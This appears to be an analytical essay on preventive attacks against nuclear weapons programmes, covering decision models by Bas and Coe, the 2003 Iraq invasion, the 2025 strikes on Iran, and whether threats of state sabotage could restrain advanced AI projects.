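Even when an attack passes this test, waiting for better evidence may be better still. A government that is 50 percent sure of the danger expects to lose 2.5 if it does nothing. If it attacks now, it expects to lose 2.25, which is 1 for the attack and 1.25 for the chance that the danger is real and the attack fails. Now suppose it waits a year while inspectors find out the truth, and a real programme has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in that time. If there is no programme, the government loses nothing. If there is one, it loses 5 if the programme succeeds during the year and 3.5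 on average if it attacks afterwards. The expected loss is

0.5 × (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 3.5) = 1.8.

Waiting is better unless a real programme has more than a 67 percent chance of succeeding within the year. If the inspectors have only an even chance of learning the truth, that threshold falls to 33 percent.

This calculation assumes that the government would notice if the weapon were finished. If it might not, as with South Africa's bombs, a late attack could hit a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

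### A weapon that reaches a rival by chance

In June 1946, the month Baruch presented his plan for international control, President Truman wrote himself a note: "Get plenty of Atomic Bombs on hand—drop one on Stalin". But he never tried to stop the Soviet programme by force. Bas and Coe (2012) use a bargaining model in *Arms Diffusion and War* to explain why a state may let a rival catch up.

Two states divide something worth 1 a year, such as influence over a region. One already has the new weapon, and each year there is a chance λ that the other gets it too. The armed state would win a war with probability p before that happens and p′ afterwards, and a war would cost the two states c₁ and c₂ a year from then on. The rival can't bind itself not to use its new strength to demand more. The most it can offer for peace is the whole stake until the weapon arrives. The armed state attacks if even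 this is not enough, which is when

Dλ[(p − p′) − (c₁ + c₂)] > 1 − p + c₁.

D is roughly the number of future years that count, given that people put less weight on distant benefits. The left side is what the armed state expects to lose later by keeping the peace now, and the right side is what it gives up this year by fighting.

War is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, probable and long-lasting. Suppose that p is 0.9, each side's cost is 0.05 and D is 19. If the weapon would cut p to 0.5, the armed state attacks when the yearly chance of arrival is above 2.6 percent. If the weapon would cut p only to 0.75, the chance must be above 16 percent. If the shift is no larger than the two sides' costs combined, the state never attacks. If the shift matters for fewer years, so that D is 9, the 2.6 percent threshold rises to 5.6 percent.

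The chance that a rival will finish the weapon in a given year usually rises as it makes progress, so the armed state has reason to put off war until the danger looks close. The rival may then get lucky and finish early, as the Soviet Union did in 1949. The rival also has reason to hide its progress, even when everyone knows about the programme. The armed state would attack just before the weapon was ready if it could see everything, but when it sees nothing, it has to spread its estimate of the completion date over many years. No single year may then look urgent enough for a war.

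Bas and Coe find that war can break out even when neither side has the weapon yet. A state may prefer to fight at once if it expects its rival to get the weapon first, or if it expects war as soon as either side gets it.

### Watching a programme that is only partly visible

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), also by Bas and Coe, divides the rival's programme into two steps, such as making the material and then building the bomb. Each year the rival has some chance of completing its current step, and the watching state has some chance of learning which step the rival has reached. In the cases that matter here, the watching state attacks as soon as it learns that the first step is complete. It may also attack after several years without news because it grows more suspicious.

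How suspicious the state should become depends on which step is harder. Suppose the first step has a 30 percent chance of completion each year. If the second has a 10 percent chance, a programme is likely to get stuck there, and after five years without news the state should be 77 percent sure that the first step is complete. If the second has a 50 percent chance, the figure after five years is 38 percent and never rises above 43, because a programme that had completed the first step would probably have produced a weapon by now. The model assumes that everyone learns of a finished weapon immediately. If a weapon could stay hidden, the absence of news would reassure the state much less.

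*Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe 2012), which contains an early version of the model, describes how chance alone can lead the same two states to different outcomes. The rival may finish before anyone expects it to. The watcher may learn in time and attack, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. It may attack on suspicion, and the war may turn out to be "mistaken", meaning that the programme had not completed the first step and the attacker could have waited. Or a crisis may build until news arrives that the programme is still rudimentary, as Coe thinks may have happened with Iraq in the 1990s.

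These outcomes trade off against each other. In the next table, the watcher attacks when it learns that the first step is complete or believes the chance that it is complete exceeds 30 percent. A lucky programme can complete both steps in one year.

| Chance of completing a step, per year | Chance of news, per year | Years without news before an attack | Rival gets the weapon | Mistaken attack | Attack after the first step |
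|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 1 | 28% | 44% | 28% |
| 40% | 20% | 2 | 38% | 28% | 34% |
| 20% | 20% | 3 | 21% | 39% | 40% |
| 50% | 60% | 1 | 36% | 29% | 36% |

Slowing the programme from 50 to 40 percent, perhaps through export controls or sabotage, makes a weapon more likely because the watcher then feels safe enough to wait a second year, and the extra year helps the programme more than the slower pace hurts it. A slowdown to 20 percent is large enough to help.

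Better monitoring also makes a weapon more likely in this example, though it prevents many mistaken attacks. When the watcher learns that the programme is still on its first step, it waits another year, and the programme may finish both steps in that time. If the watcher never attacked on suspicion alone, tripling the chance of news would instead cut the chance of a weapon from 83 to 63 percent. Bas and Coe likewise find that better monitoring backfires only when it starts from a low level and the watcher is quick to attack.

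The result supports watching closely after a modest success, when officials are tempted to relax. It is a weak argument against monitoring, because the rival in this model always pursues the weapon unless there is a deal, while a real government that expects to be caught may not start.

### How often states have attacked

Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* summarises Bas and Coe's test of the model on 219 peacetime cases. States attacked in about 6 percent of cases when the nuclear programme seemed less than four years from success, and in 1.9 percent when it seemed further off. They were more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack when success seemed near.

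The "cases" are probably single years, because Bas and Coe's online appendix describes a test covering only 22 episodes, each a programme or part of one, and gives start and end dates for each. If the cases are years, 6 percent is a yearly rate, and a programme that seemed close to success for four years would have a 22 percent chance of being attacked (1 − 0.94⁴). Someone who read the figure as 6 percent of programmes would greatly underestimate the danger of war.

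The two rates also imply that the test includes between 4 and 13 attacks in total, so a few doubtful classifications could change the rates noticeably. Bas and Coe had to make several such judgments. They left out American and British strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998 as punishment rather than prevention, and they mostly used American estimates of a programme's progress even when another country was the likely attacker. They report that several alternative choices did not change the overall result. But leaders who already want a war may also encourage alarming estimates, and the rates don't show whether attacks happened for that reason or as an honest response to intelligence.

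States sometimes negotiate instead of using force. In a later paper, Bas and Coe argue that a deal to stop a programme is possible only if the alternative is a damaging conflict, and that such deals tend to come early or late in a programme. A late deal has to be more generous because the programme is worth more by then, so a government that expects a generous offer later may refuse an early one.

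A deal also needs good enough inspection. In Coe's version, suppose the two sides would lose 10 in total from a war, the weapon would shift 20 from one side to the other, and a programme has a 30 percent chance of success each year. Inspectors then need at least a 43 percent chance of noticing a secret restart each year. If the weapon would shift 40, even perfect inspection would not be enough, because cheating would be more tempting than anything the other side could offer for compliance.

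### The false alarm in Iraq

The United States invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003 and found no nuclear weapons programme. In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, Debs and Monteiro (2013) argue that preventing an Iraqi bomb was the main motive, and that the decision was rational given what American leaders knew and feared.

In their model, building a weapon takes money and time. If a stronger state could detect every attempt, its threat to attack would deter its rival from trying, and there would be no war however much the weapon mattered. War becomes possible because the rival may try in secret. War is more likely when the stronger state has poor information about its rival's efforts and when the shift in power is large compared with the losses from an attack.

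Both conditions held for Iraq. American leaders remembered their quick victory in 1991 and expected another easy war, while a nuclear Iraq would have been almost impossible to invade. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they also feared that Iraq might give a weapon to terrorists, and they had less faith that their intelligence agencies would warn them in time. North Korea had a real programme, but its conventional weapons could do enormous damage, so an attack would have led to far greater losses. The United States also had few options against North Korea even without a bomb, so a bomb would have changed less.

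Debs and Monteiro connect the decision with the "one percent doctrine", attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, which holds that a government should treat some unlikely but very harmful events as certain. If an attack is sure to succeed, the rule above justifies it against a 1 percent danger only when the loss from the danger would be more than 100 times the loss from the attack. Treating the danger as certain would justify the attack whenever the loss from the danger would be greater than the loss from the attack.

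The political scientist David Lake disagrees that the war was rational. He argues that American leaders did not look hard enough at the war's likely toll and ignored evidence that Iraq's programmes had ended, while Saddam Hussein misjudged how determined the Americans were. Debs and Monteiro answer that Saddam's strategy was risky but not irrational, since he hoped that France or Russia would prevent an invasion. They also concede that their theory cannot explain why American leaders thought an Iraqi bomb would matter so much. This concession is important because a leader who assumes a high enough loss can use the rule to justify almost any attack.

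The decision also looks weak because waiting was possible. UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported that three months of inspections had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Hans Blix, who led the search for other banned weapons, wanted a few more months. American intelligence had expected an Iraqi bomb only later in the decade, unless Iraq got fissile material from abroad. The chance that Iraq would finish a bomb during those months was therefore far below the 33 or 67 percent at which waiting stops being worthwhile in the earlier example.

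A few months' delay would have done very little harm compared with the war that followed, in which about 4,500 American soldiers and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died. Supporters of the invasion did have some reasons not to wait. The inspectors had missed Iraq's programme before 1991, they were back only because of the threat of war, and the United States could not keep an invasion force in the desert forever.

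### The attacks on Iran

In 2025, inspectors could largely see Iran's nuclear programme, and the main uncertainty was what Iran intended to do with it. Iran was a "threshold" state, able to build a weapon quickly if it chose to. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) describes this position as a gamble, because rivals may hold back for fear of provoking the country into building a bomb, or they may attack before it can. Iran at first treated its programme as a source of leverage, but its security worsened in 2024.

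Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and scientists on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan nine days later. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a weapon. Israel argued that it could not safely wait for Iran to decide to build one, because the remaining steps would be quick and easy to hide. This argument is stronger than the one about Iraq, since the enriched uranium certainly existed, but a short breakout time does not show that a country has decided to build a weapon.

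Just before the attack, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. This contained some 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten of the agency's "significant quantities". After the attack, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and the inspectors left in early July. Some came back later in the summer, but not to the three bombed sites. In November the agency reported that it could no longer account for the stock. Satellite images showed craters and blocked tunnels, but not whether the containers were still underneath. An early American assessment was that the attack had delayed the programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated a delay of up to two years. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again.

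An attack can therefore make a weapon less likely to arrive and still leave outsiders less sure that none exists. Suppose an attack halves the yearly chance of arrival from 10 to 5 percent, but the loss of inspections lengthens the average detection lag from two years to ten. By the earlier calculation, if no weapon has been detected, the long-run chance that one already exists rises from 20 to 50 percent. Governments that expect to lose their inspectors should count this added uncertainty as a drawback of attacking.

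Debs and Monteiro opposed a strike on Iran in 2013. They thought that it would bring heavy losses, that it would probably not end the programme and might intensify it, and that American and Israeli nuclear weapons would limit what Iran could gain from a bomb. The attackers' losses in June 2025 were smaller than Debs and Monteiro's argument suggests. About 30 people died in Israel and around 1,000 in Iran. It was harder to judge whether the strikes did more than delay the programme, because the people best placed to check had lost access.

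### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Some writers expect similar threats to restrain advanced AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which no state tries to gain decisive power over the others through AI because it expects its rivals to sabotage the project. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other.

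*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate, from cyberattacks and the corruption of a model to the destruction of data centres or chip factories. By its account, a regime based on such sabotage may arise by default. The United States and Israel have already done something similar, using malicious software to damage Iranian centrifuges. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are not advocating attacks but analysing threats that states can already make, as Cold War strategists analysed nuclear war without wanting one. They also suggest building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

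The proposal has an advantage over a race, because rivals who fear sabotage have a reason to slow down. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that stability requires each side to see enough of the other's work and to be able to disrupt it. It is difficult to see enough when the decisive work may happen on an unreleased model inside a known company, in data centres that also serve customers.

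Suppose a bid for dominance takes 12 months, and rivals need 12 months on average to discover it and two more months to prepare an attack. The chance that they are ready in time is 1 − e^(−10/12), or 57 percent. If AI speeds up the research so that the bid takes only six months, the chance falls to 28 percent. A state that would gain 100 by succeeding and lose 60 by being stopped will go ahead unless the chance of being stopped is above 62.5 percent, so neither bid is deterred, even if every attack succeeds.

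Rivals could try to make up for poor information by acting on weaker suspicion. If an attacker loses only 0.1 from sabotage, instead of the 1 in the first example, sabotage is worthwhile whenever the danger is more than 4 percent likely. Deniable methods with such small losses would therefore tempt states to attack many harmless projects, and each victim would have to decide whether to retaliate.

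*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI projects may become so well protected against cyberattacks and other covert sabotage that only missile strikes could stop them, and that deterrence resting on missiles alone would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat missile strikes as a last resort and think that a carefully maintained regime could avoid escalation. Avoiding it depends on cyberattacks and other covert sabotage continuing to work while AI improves both attack and defence.

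The history of nuclear programmes gives little reason to believe threats of open force between great powers. The targets of past preventive attacks had no nuclear weapons, and fear of retaliation helped protect North Korea even before it had a bomb. The states most likely to seek AI dominance are the United States and China, both of which have nuclear weapons. Each might doubt that the other would bomb its data centres on incomplete evidence. A threat of covert sabotage is more believable, but sabotage may only delay a project, and the developer can keep copies of the model elsewhere.

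Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang may still be right that rivals will try sabotage whether or not anyone plans for it. Governments could make such a confrontation less dangerous by agreeing beforehand on what counts as a bid for dominance and letting each other check for one. A government that saw something suspicious would then have an alternative to sabotage and more time to find out whether its suspicion was right.
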